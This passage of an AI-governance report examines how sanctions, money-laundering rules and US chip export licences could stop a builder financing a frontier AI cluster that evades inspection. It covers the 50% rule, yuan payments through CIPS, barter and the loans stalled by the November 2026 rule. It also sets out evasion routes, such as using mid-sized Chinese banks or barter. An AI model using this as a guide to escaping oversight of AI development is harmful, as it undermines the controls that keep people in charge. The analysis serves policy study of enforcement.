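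Restricted chips can be sold on the black market. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the price of export-restricted Nvidia chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026, so a lender that ignored Western law might give the collateral some value. But SemiAnalysis' figures imply that a one-gigawatt cluster holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a smuggling market probably couldn't absorb that many without prices collapsing. A bank that answers to Western regulators could not count on a black-market sale.

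### Why the builder has to come back

Once the chips are running, a hostile government has little spending left to block until they need replacing. Hardware makes up 70% of the reference cluster's cost, and replacing it every three to five years costs an average of $7 billion to $11.7 billion a year before interest. The rest lasts much longer. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft now assumes its data center buildings will last 25 years.

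So a builder that wants to stay near the frontier must return to chip sellers every few years, pay them billions of dollars and, unless it can fund itself, find lenders again. This gives a government that failed to stop the first purchase another chance. Sanctions or export controls imposed two years after the cluster opens would leave the existing chips running but could still prevent the upgrade. Buying the replacements early would not help much, because chips in a warehouse fall behind the frontier as fast as chips in use. A builder with its own source of competitive chips would not depend on outside sellers for the upgrade.

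Cutting off spare parts would have a much weaker effect. If GB300s failed as often as the H100s in Zeoli's example, the reference cluster would need about 4,000 replacement chips a year, and the builder could stockpile several years' supply. The builder would also need spare networking and cooling equipment, but the cluster would probably lose capacity slowly.

### A builder who wants only one training run

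Some builders may not need to buy replacement chips. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the trained model is a file that remains usable after the cluster closes. To stop the training, a government would have to act while the builder was still raising money, buying chips or training. The builder could not easily rent a cluster instead of building one, because the owner could shut it down on a government's orders.

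The short timetable makes the loan harder to get, because a lender normally expects years of rent and here the rent would stop after the run. If the builder borrowed $35 billion for a year at 15%, it would owe $40.25 billion at the end. Selling the chips at 80% of their original price would bring in $28 billion, so the builder would have to repay about $12 billion from other funds, or the full $40.25 billion if it could not sell them. Even in an open market, selling nearly half a million chips at once would push the price down.

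A builder that plans only one training run is therefore a poor customer for any lender that wants to be repaid from the project. It would need a backer that didn't expect to get most of its money back, such as a government that wanted the model for its own use. A company that planned to sell AI services would find a single run less attractive, because its model would soon fall behind its competitors'. It would also need chips to serve its customers, although older chips could do much of that work.

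### A builder content with old chips

A builder who does not mind falling behind can wait much longer before replacing its chips. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after Amazon's cloud business first offered them. Epoch AI also looked at notable models beyond the largest and found that developers had trained some of them on chips released up to 6.5 years earlier, although the median for this wider group was only 2.1 years.

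A longer repayment period can also keep annual payments down when interest rates are high. Repaying $35 billion over eight years at 15% takes $7.8 billion a year, less than the annual payment over five years at 5.75%. Few lenders would wait eight years for their money, so in practice this option suits a builder that pays with its own funds.

Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so Princeton CITP expects commercial owners to replace them when power is scarce. A builder that is not trying to make a profit can keep using them for longer. Power costs $1.3 billion a year, and wasting some of it is far cheaper than buying new hardware.

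How much a later restriction achieves against this builder depends on what the government fears. Blocking the upgrade is enough to keep the builder away from the frontier, and the gap will widen every year. It does much less if the government fears any model above a fixed level of capability, because chips that can train such a model when new can still train it six years later, and better software may let them train a stronger one. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of his company's equipment in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

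## How sanctions and money-laundering rules reach a payment made abroad

A builder has to pay its chip supplier whether or not it borrows the money, and has to pay again every few years for replacements. A payment in dollars usually passes through banks in New York, even when the buyer, the seller and the cluster are all outside the United States. American sanctions get much of their reach abroad from this routing.

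### One payment, step by step

Suppose a data center company in Malaysia owes a server maker in Taiwan $2.2 billion for racks of AI chips. That sum is about the size of one stage of the Anthropic chip loan and about 6% of the reference cluster's hardware bill.

The Malaysian company's bank keeps a dollar account at a large New York bank, which makes dollar payments on its behalf. A bank that provides this service to foreign banks is called a correspondent bank. The Taiwanese company's bank has a similar account at a second New York bank.

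The Malaysian bank debits its customer's account and sends an instruction to its correspondent, normally over Swift. Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks but does not move money. The first New York bank then pays the second through CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments, or through the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. The second bank credits the Taiwanese bank, which credits the server maker. The settlement between the two New York banks is called dollar clearing.

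| Bank | What it checks | Whose law lets it freeze the money |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank in Malaysia | who the buyer is, who owns it, where its money comes from, names on sanctions lists | Malaysia's |
| First New York bank | the names in the payment message, against the US sanctions list | the United States' |
| Second New York bank | the same names again | the United States' |
| Seller's bank in Taiwan | who the seller is, names on sanctions lists | Taiwan's |

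If a sanctioned party has an interest in the payment, the New York bank must block it. The bank puts the money in a separate account and reports it within ten business days to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions. The owner keeps title to the money but needs a licence to get it back. If the payment is forbidden but no blocked party has an interest in it, the bank rejects it and returns the money to the sender. A builder can recover from a rejected payment fairly easily, but a blocked one would cost it $2.2 billion.

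New York's role in dollar payments dates from the growth of dollar banking in London. *The Dollar's Dominance* (Schenk, 2026) describes how cross-border dollar payments grew so fast in the late 1960s that New York's correspondent banks became a bottleneck. In 1970 the city's banks started CHIPS, a system for settling dollar payments. *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization* (Greene, 2026) reports that CHIPS handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025. Hong Kong's own dollar settlement system averaged only $93 billion a day, less than 5% as much. HSBC, which settles those payments, also has a large American business to protect, so paying through Hong Kong would do little to help a sanctioned builder.

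The New York banks see the Malaysian company's name in the payment message but usually don't know who owns it. American rules require a correspondent bank to examine the foreign bank it serves, but generally not that bank's customers. The Malaysian bank therefore does most of the checking on who the owners are, although it is the bank over which Washington has the least authority.

### The 50% rule

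To make sanctions harder to avoid, OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014) extends them to any company in which blocked parties together own 50% or more, even if the company is not on the sanctions list. If one listed person owns 30% of the Malaysian company and another owns 20%, banks must treat the company as blocked.

The rule also covers indirect ownership. If a listed person owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of the data center company, both companies are blocked. The listed person's economic share of the data center company is only a quarter, but OFAC does not multiply the percentages. Once OFAC lists an owner, the rule covers all such companies immediately, even those OFAC has not identified.

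As written, OFAC's 50% rule does not cover a builder in which a listed backer owns 49%. But the law firm Davis Polk describes newer OFAC guidance on sham transactions, under which control can matter as well as ownership. Between 2022 and 2025, OFAC brought several enforcement actions over an American trust. It considered the trust blocked because a listed person could direct it, although that person owned less than half. Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50% rule. The uncertainty probably makes banks more cautious about any builder with a listed minority owner.

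### Primary sanctions and the BNP Paribas case

Primary sanctions apply to Americans, American companies and anyone in the United States, and they cover property there. Their main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The older Trading with the Enemy Act provides legal authority for the embargo on Cuba.

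IEEPA also makes it an offence to cause somebody else to break the rules. A foreign bank that sends a sanctioned customer's dollars through New York can therefore violate American law from abroad by causing an American bank to perform a forbidden service.

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate both acts. According to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*, it had processed billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers between 2004 and 2012. It agreed to forfeit more than $8.8 billion and pay a fine of $140 million. A law firm's summary, *BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion*, reports that New York's financial regulator also made the bank dismiss several employees and suspend dollar clearing through its New York branch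 and other affiliates for a year.

The forfeiture was about as large as the forbidden payments. A bank that earned a 1% fee on such payments and forfeited their full value when caught would lose money on average if it were caught more than 1% of the time. Few banks would take that risk for one customer's chip order. A long suspension of dollar clearing could also cost a large bank more than the fine.

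But the payments had continued for eight years, and the investigation began with a whistleblower's tip. BNP Paribas had hidden its customers' identities from the American banks, so those banks' screening did not catch the payments. A similar investigation might end long after a secret cluster had finished its training runs. The case is evidence that large banks fear punishment, but it is weaker evidence that they will notice a forbidden payment in time.

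### Secondary sanctions and the order of December 2023

Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no US link. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and some also rest on statutes about a single country, such as the Iran sanctions law of 2010. Even if a foreign bank has broken no American law, the US government can penalize it by ordering American banks not to hold accounts for it.

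On 22 December 2023, President Biden used this power against banks serving Russia's arms industry by signing Executive Order 14114, which added a section to an earlier order on Russia. The consultancy K2 Integrity explains that the section lets OFAC either block a foreign bank's property or restrict its correspondent accounts, with no American link required. The National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023) notes that a bank that loses its US correspondent accounts effectively loses access to the American financial system.

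Not asking questions doesn't protect a bank, because the order covers significant transactions that it makes "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) warns that the order also covers indirect help, such as serving a customer who deals with the Russian arms industry.

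Banks reacted within weeks. By March 2024, Reuters was reporting that Russian oil companies faced payment delays of up to several months because banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had become more cautious. First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank had suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and China's fell by about 16% in March.

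Export figures measure refused payments imperfectly, because exports also depend on demand and prices. Chinese exports to Russia soon recovered and were about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2023, even though the Treasury widened the order's scope in June 2024. The order seems to have made payments slower and more expensive without stopping the trade.

Delay would still do more harm to a cluster than to most trade. A three-month delay would cost the reference cluster's builder about $1.4 billion, at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for American data centers.

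### What anti-money-laundering rules add

Sanctions rules tell a bank whom it may not serve. AML rules require it to learn whom it is serving, and most countries have such rules because they have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. A bank has four main duties:

- **Customer identification.** The bank confirms that the company exists and that the people acting for it are who they claim to be.
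- **Beneficial ownership.** The bank finds the people behind the company. American rules require it to identify anyone who owns at least 25%, and one person who controls the company.
- **Source of funds.** For a risky customer, the bank asks where the money came from and may want to see accounts, contracts or tax records.
- **Suspicious activity reports.** The bank tells the authorities about payments that look criminal or make no business sense, and may not warn the customer.

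Under its 50% rule, OFAC adds up stakes of any size, but a bank that follows only the 25% ownership test may never ask about the smaller owners. Careful banks therefore ask for more than the minimum.

These duties work well against a builder with stolen money or a false identity, but they do little against one with a known owner and legal income, because avoiding inspections of AI training is not a financial crime. Under American law, sending even legally earned money into or out of the United States can still count as laundering if it is meant to promote certain crimes, including a breach of export controls. The bank would have to know or suspect that the chips were going to a forbidden destination.

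A suspicious activity report does not stop a payment. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023, so a report about a server purchase could easily go unread until the chips had arrived. Banks could use this reporting system to flag large purchases of AI hardware, as has been proposed, but someone at the agency that receives the reports would need to know what a frontier cluster looks like and have the power to act quickly.

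### Power over the hub, and its critics

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are. A government that has legal authority over a hub, and the laws and agencies to use it, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny rivals access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

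Dollar clearing fits this account because records at New York banks helped prosecutors build the case against BNP Paribas, and under the 2023 order, foreign banks risked losing access to dollar clearing in New York.

Critics mostly question how long such power lasts once a government starts using it. Daniel McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023) argues that repeated sanctions give other governments a reason to rely less on the dollar, though the effects so far are modest. Farrell and Newman also expected targets to look for ways around the hubs.

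The US may also be unable to use this power without doing too much harm to its other interests, which would make the power much less useful. In August 2026 the US Treasury announced "Operation Economic Outcast", a campaign against Iran's global financial connections. China receives more than 80% of Iran's oil shipments, but the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave no specifics about how the campaign would target China (Tang and Amiri, 2026, *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge*). President Trump was about to host China's leader, Xi Jinping, and wanted to preserve a trade truce. Sanctions experts interviewed for Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* said the campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats.

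### A lawful buyer whom nobody has listed

Suppose the Malaysian company belongs to a local billionaire who is on no sanctions list. It has bought the chips lawfully and intends to keep AI inspectors out. Its bank checks the owner and finds a real person with a legal fortune. The New York banks find none of the names on a sanctions list, so the payment reaches the server maker with every bank having followed the rules.

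The US government could change that quickly. The president can start a new sanctions programme by executive order, without waiting for Congress, if he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. If OFAC then listed the billionaire, the 50% rule would cover the company the same day, and banks in New York would freeze any later dollar payment.

The effect of a sanctions listing would depend on its timing. If the builder paid for the hardware in 16 equal payments, a listing after the fourth would leave it with a quarter of its chips. A listing after the last would block only future upgrades and services. A government that wants to use sanctions this way has to learn about the cluster early, and sanctions screening will not detect an owner who isn't on the list.

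### A listed owner who pays in yuan

Suppose a sanctioned government owns the company and orders servers from a Chinese maker. It pays in yuan through the Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China opened in 2015. A Chinese bank can settle the payment without an American or European bank. It may not need Swift either, because direct members of CIPS can send instructions through CIPS itself. Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* cites an estimate that Swift messages accompanied 80% of CIPS payments in 2022, but more banks have since become direct members.

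Primary sanctions have little reach over a payment made abroad unless an American company takes part. Nvidia is barred from selling to a blocked buyer in any currency, so paying in yuan helps a builder only if its supplier is outside American jurisdiction.

Secondary sanctions can still deter large Chinese banks, which do a lot of business in dollars. Greene finds that American sanctions have discouraged them from handling Iran's oil payments directly. Mid-sized Chinese banks with few links to the dollar system reportedly handle much of this business instead. Threatening to close their American accounts is much less effective because they have less to lose.

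Iran's oil trade shows that such banks can handle cluster-sized sums. The US Treasury estimated Iran's 2024 oil export revenue at about $43 billion, and buyers paid most of it in yuan, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. That is more than the reference cluster's hardware cost, though Iran received it over a year and from many buyers.

CIPS itself has ample capacity. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan, about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). At that exchange rate, the whole $35 billion hardware bill is about 233 billion yuan, less than a third of what CIPS handled on an average day in June.

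Yuan are much less useful outside trade with China. Greene reports that Iran has paid as much as 30% to 50% of its oil's market price to obtain dollars and euros illicitly. At the same rate, a builder would have to spend $50 billion to $70 billion to deliver $35 billion to a supplier that insisted on dollars. It would avoid the extra cost if it bought from a Chinese supplier that accepted yuan.

The builder also needs a source of yuan. Greene finds that in March 2026 Russia's banks apparently did not have enough yuan to meet customers' demand for foreign currency, although Russia sells China large amounts of oil and gas. A government that runs a trade surplus with China could pay for a cluster in yuan more easily than a private company whose wealth is in dollars.

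### Barter and netting

A builder might avoid almost all bank payments through barter, where the two sides exchange goods, or netting, where they cancel what they owe each other and pay only the difference. For example, a sanctioned oil exporter could send China $35 billion of oil and receive $35 billion of servers, with no payment for a bank to screen.

Iran's trade with China looks like a mixture of barter and ordinary payment. The Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran's toll booth* describes Iran exchanging discounted oil for Chinese goods and investment. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in September 2026 that the deals use yuan, middlemen and special structures. Banks are also still involved.

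Sanctions cover goods and services as well as money, so a forbidden deal is still illegal when it is done by barter. OFAC can sanction a server maker that supplies a blocked buyer. But barter doesn't pass through a bank in New York that could stop it, so the government has to find out about the deal through customs data, ship tracking or intelligence.

The scale is also an obstacle. A server maker has no use for $35 billion of oil, so a trading company or a government would have to take the oil and pay it in money. The reference cluster's hardware would cost about 80% of Iran's 2024 oil revenue. Few exporters could give up that much, and a private builder would have nothing comparable to trade.

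Some builders might try stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency, but these have controls and size limits of their own.

### How large the alternative to the dollar has become

The dollar accounted for 51.3% of payments by value over Swift in October 2026, according to *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), a report on Swift's data by Russia's state news agency, РИА Новости. The euro had 20.82%, a record low, and the yuan had 2.95%. Payments within the euro area inflate the euro's share. Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2025) also gives figures that exclude these payments, in which the dollar's share is higher and the yuan's is lower.

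These figures miss yuan payments that don't go through Swift. Ding (2026), in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure*, reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan's share at 6% to 7% when the count includes CIPS and banks' internal transfers. Pan has an interest in a high figure, but the Swift figures clearly need some upward adjustment.

| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
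|---|---|---|
| Swift payments, October 2026 (РИА Новости) | 51.3% | 2.95% |
| Swift payments outside the euro area, October 2025 (Swift) | 57.7% | 1.87% |
| Payments including CIPS and internal transfers, 2026 (Ding) | – | 6–7% |
| Average daily clearing (Greene) | $2,014 billion on CHIPS, 2025 | about $124 billion on CIPS, June 2026 |

CIPS is therefore only about 6% as large as CHIPS, though its network is wide. At the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily.

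It's hard to tell how much of the growth comes from avoiding sanctions. CIPS traffic rose nearly 50% in March 2026, after the United States attacked Iran, to a record 920.5 billion yuan a day, then fell after the April ceasefire. In *What the Iran War Tells Us About the Dollar’s Vulnerability*, Steil interprets this as traders moving to yuan while the threat of sanctions was high and then returning to dollars. The share price of the majority owner of Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank under US sanctions, rose and fell at the same times.

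Greene is more doubtful, with good reason. Hong Kong's dollar clearing also rose by 31% in March, which suggests that nervous investors caused part of the jump. Hong Kong's yuan clearing system, which handles far more money than CIPS, was 7% less busy between March and June than a year earlier. Bond investment makes up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by 凤凰网. Much of the traffic on CIPS therefore has nothing to do with buying goods, sanctioned or not.

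But CIPS set another daily record in August, and Hoffman (2026) concludes in *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* that the spring spike now looks like a small but permanent gain.

### Does using sanctions wear them out?

Steil compares dollar sanctions to antibiotics, which work best when doctors use them selectively and lose their effect as resistance develops. On this view, sanctions against AI clusters would stop a few builders now but push other countries towards payment systems that the US government cannot see. Scholars raised this worry after the 2008 financial crisis, before the war in Ukraine, according to Phenomenal World, which published Schenk's essay.

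Trade figures partly support the argument. The yuan's share of payments for China's goods trade rose from about 12–13% in 2018 to nearly 30% in 2026. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, attributes much of the rise to Western sanctions on Russia. Russian officials say that more than 90% of trade between Russia and China is now in yuan and roubles, according to Guancha. China's government is also learning from Russia's experience and now puts financial security ahead of investment returns, according to Cheung (2025) in *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War*.

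Countries that do not fear sanctions have changed much less. The dollar still makes up 58% of the world's foreign reserves, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dollar Dominance Monitor*, and the yuan about 2%, according to Garcia Herrero. CLS's *Global currency makeup* (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements' 2025 survey found no weakening of the dollar in currency trading. China's capital controls also hold the yuan back, because foreigners want a currency they can freely invest and exchange.

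The dollar's global share is a poor guide to whether sanctions can stop one cluster. Even if the yuan never replaces the dollar, the builder needs only one supplier with enough chips and a few banks that will accept its money. Iran's oil trade shows that a sanctioned government can find such banks.

How much an AI sanctions programme would add to the resistance depends on its targets. Most banks and governments would have little reason to leave the dollar if the US sanctioned only a handful of defiant builders, but many would have a reason if it cut off a large Chinese bank for serving one of those builders. Cutting off the bank could also set off the trade conflict that Washington avoided over Iran. If the supplier is Chinese, the threat to its bank may therefore be too damaging to carry out. If the chips are American-designed, the US government can refuse the licence to export them, which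 would be less damaging.

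## What happens to a loan when the chips need an export licence

The US government can stop a chip purchase by refusing an export licence, without punishing a foreign bank. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American-designed chips. Its decisions matter to lenders because a borrower whose chips never arrive has no income or collateral. Lenders can also break export law themselves.

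### When a lender breaks export law

General Prohibition 10, a clause of the US export regulations, forbids anyone, American or not, to finance, buy, sell, move, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that somebody has broken the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. A Singaporean bank that pays for Nvidia chips, knowing that the borrower lacks a required licence, can breach the clause even if the payment does not go through the US banking system.

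"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the bureau can infer knowledge when somebody deliberately avoids the facts. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. For one $2.2 billion stage of a chip loan, that could be as much as $4.4 billion, while the lender would earn less than $0.7 billion from five years of interest at 5.75%.

In October 2024 the bureau published guidance for banks on avoiding such breaches. It recommended checking customers against the government's lists of restricted companies and looking for warning signs, such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods. It did not generally expect banks to look for these signs while a payment was under way. They could review payments afterwards and, if they found a problem, hold back further business until they had resolved it. A bank that followed this advice might pay for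 the first stage of a chip purchase and discover a violation before paying for the second.

The bureau and FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives suspicious activity reports, had already asked banks to report suspected evasion of export controls. Their joint notices covered evasion involving Russia and Belarus from 2022, and evasion worldwide from November 2023. Banks put a set keyword in these reports so that investigators can find them among the millions filed each year.

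Buying Chinese chips doesn't entirely remove the risk. In May 2025 the bureau warned that dealing in Huawei's Ascend chips could breach General Prohibition 10, because their production had probably violated American export controls. A Chinese state bank might ignore that warning, but a European bank with a New York branch would have to take it seriously.

### The guidance of May 2026

Since November 2023, advanced chips have needed a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is located. In January 2025 the Biden administration made this requirement part of a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and sellers asked whether the older requirement still applied.

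Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence even if it is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The bureau let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

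This left a large gap, because a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that closed the gap took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets two new licence requirements:

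| Location of the data center | When advanced chips need a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | always | buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, subject to reporting |
| any foreign country | when the data center provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |

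Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

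The reference cluster would hold about 480,000 newer and faster chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, notes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Splitting the cluster into ten smaller sites would not keep it below the threshold, because operators must add together the computing power of data centers they have linked to work as one.

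The requirement also applies if the customer changes later. An operator that installs its chips for a Japanese company needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese one afterwards. A lender must therefore monitor the operator's customers for the whole life of the loan. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A builder could look for a country outside the five, but the commerce secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A lender would have to consider whether the host country might be added to the list during construction.

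Outside the five countries, a non-Chinese builder with no Chinese customers may not need a licence under the new rule, even if it turns away AI inspectors. Older licence requirements still apply to some other places, including the Gulf states.

### The loans that stalled

The weeks after the announcement are a rough natural experiment, because the law changed suddenly while the borrowers and lenders stayed the same. The fullest account is a Reuters report, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, which AsiaOne (2026) and The Business Times (4 December 2026) both published. Much of it relies on unnamed sources who knew about the deals.

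Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September 2026. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and Singapore's United Overseas Bank (UOB) are now asking whether it can legally import the chips and rent them out remotely, and what would happen if Washington delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Syndication, in which the first banks pass parts of a loan to other lenders, has stalled. Zankore has not drawn any money, but it hadn't drawn any in the two months before the rule either, so the stalled syndication is better evidence of the rule's effect.

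Nvidia, Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison are developing Zankore. The lenders still had legal questions, even though Nvidia designs the chips.

PaleBlueDot, a neocloud based in California, wants about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Lenders are asking whether the project needs a licence. South Korea is not one of the five countries and PaleBlueDot is American, so their doubt is about the customer. The answer may depend on what Xiaohongshu does with the chips, since recommending posts to its users could fall under the exception, but training a large language model probably would not. PaleBlueDot was seeking the money from private credit investors, including Brookfield, so the licence problem affects other lenders as well as banks.

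Banks paused a loan to Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, before the rule was in force. The Business Times reported the pause on 18 November in *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). The loan was for Nvidia chips that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was to use remotely. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the Singaporean bank DBS was arranging the loan and that five lenders had discussed pulling out.

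The day before, The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026) had reported that several bankers reviewing deals with Chinese customers had declined them or put them on hold. By late November, Bloomberg had counted four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal. It reported no cancelled deals. One bank had decided not to join a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026) that a private credit fund withdrew from a $300 million loan in Thailand.

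### Banks review their customers

Banks also began checking existing borrowers. Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank, is reviewing its portfolio, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026). Citigroup and Standard Chartered are pressing customers to disclose who uses their chips and prove that they comply with the rule. DBS, UOB and OCBC, the three large Singaporean banks, are making similar checks. OCBC found no major problems, because most of its data center business serves large American cloud companies, and Singapore's financial regulator told banks to remain vigilant, according to 中财网's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026).

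These banks can turn data center customers away without losing much business. Data centers make up 3% to 5% of lending at the three Singaporean banks and 0.6% at Maybank (Tan, 2026, *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*). A breach of American export law could cost them far more than losing that business.

American banks had become cautious earlier. Bridge Data Centres, a Singaporean company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, is seeking a loan that could grow to $6.6 billion. According to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to the draft that make Bridge responsible for following US export controls and the rules on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The banks could declare a default if they found a breach.

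This clause probably predates the November rule. Bloomberg's sources said the banks had made the change before news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with the founder of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chip smuggling. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal. The May guidance or the Megaspeed investigation itself is a likelier cause of the clause than the rule.

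About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in mid-November that their firms had not changed their loan terms, and that American banks faced the greater risk. By early December, European and Singaporean banks were questioning Zankore. These banks may still not have changed their contracts, since a bank can hold back money while it waits for answers.

### Proof of a licence before the money moves

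Lenders may now require borrowers to show an American licence before drawing money for chips, according to Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith, quoted by AsiaOne. Insurance is already a drawdown condition of this kind in CoreWeave's loan.

A separate loan condition requiring an export licence would leave much less room for dispute than CoreWeave's general statement about its government approvals. The lender would only need to check that the borrower has the licence, not judge how export law applies to a complicated chain of owners and tenants. If the lender checked again before paying out each part of the loan, the US government could stop the remaining payments by withdrawing the licence.

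This condition would in practice let the American licensing office veto loans from lenders it does not supervise. The lenders could waive it, but a bank that did so knowing the chips needed a licence would risk breaching General Prohibition 10.

Purush also expects data center operators to ask their customers who will use the computing power and to require them to report changes in ownership or use. Lenders would then learn more about the users than they do now.

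Two of Reuters' sources said that without a licence, lenders might lean towards cancelling a loan that a neocloud had signed but not drawn. The data center operator might then lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

### How far lenders pulled back

Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were being more careful but had not retreated from Asian data centers. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centers between 1 January and 2 December 2026, which was 45% more than in 2025 and the highest annual total since 2021. Only 14 of those 336 days fell after the rule took effect, so the total mostly reflects earlier lending and is almost no evidence of how lenders responded.

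Chinese projects also seem to account for little of the lending. Southeast Asian data centers have received $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and the bank Natixis estimates that $3.6 billion of that, or 7.5%, went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. If that is the banks' whole exposure to such projects, they could refuse all of them and still have a large business.

The true exposure is probably larger than the Natixis figure, which may leave out many loans that depend on Chinese tenants. Bridge, which has an American owner but counts ByteDance as a customer, is seeking $6.6 billion on its own, nearly twice that figure. Analysts estimate that Chinese demand accounts for 30% to 45% of Malaysia's data center capacity, according to The Business Times.

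Nvidia has offered some customers financial guarantees, promises to support the chips' resale value, and commitments to rent computing power. These reduce what lenders lose if a tenant leaves, but they can't replace an export licence. Nvidia is also subject to American export law, so it could not lawfully guarantee a purchase it knew violated that law.

A large company can also borrow in its own name. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). It had asked for $20 billion, and banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan equals about 85% of the reference cluster's hardware cost. Banks agreed to it before the November rule, and some might refuse today. But a lender that relies on a whole company's income has less reason to track each batch of chips than one whose only collateral is the chips. Licence conditions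 are therefore likely to work better on neoclouds and project companies than on a rich borrower.

### What two weeks of delay can show

The argument's third premise is that regulated institutions refuse when the law or their own risk rules require it. The November rule gives this premise some support. Lenders, including European and Singaporean banks as well as American ones, began holding back within days, without waiting for a court case or a fine. Some did so before the rule was in force.

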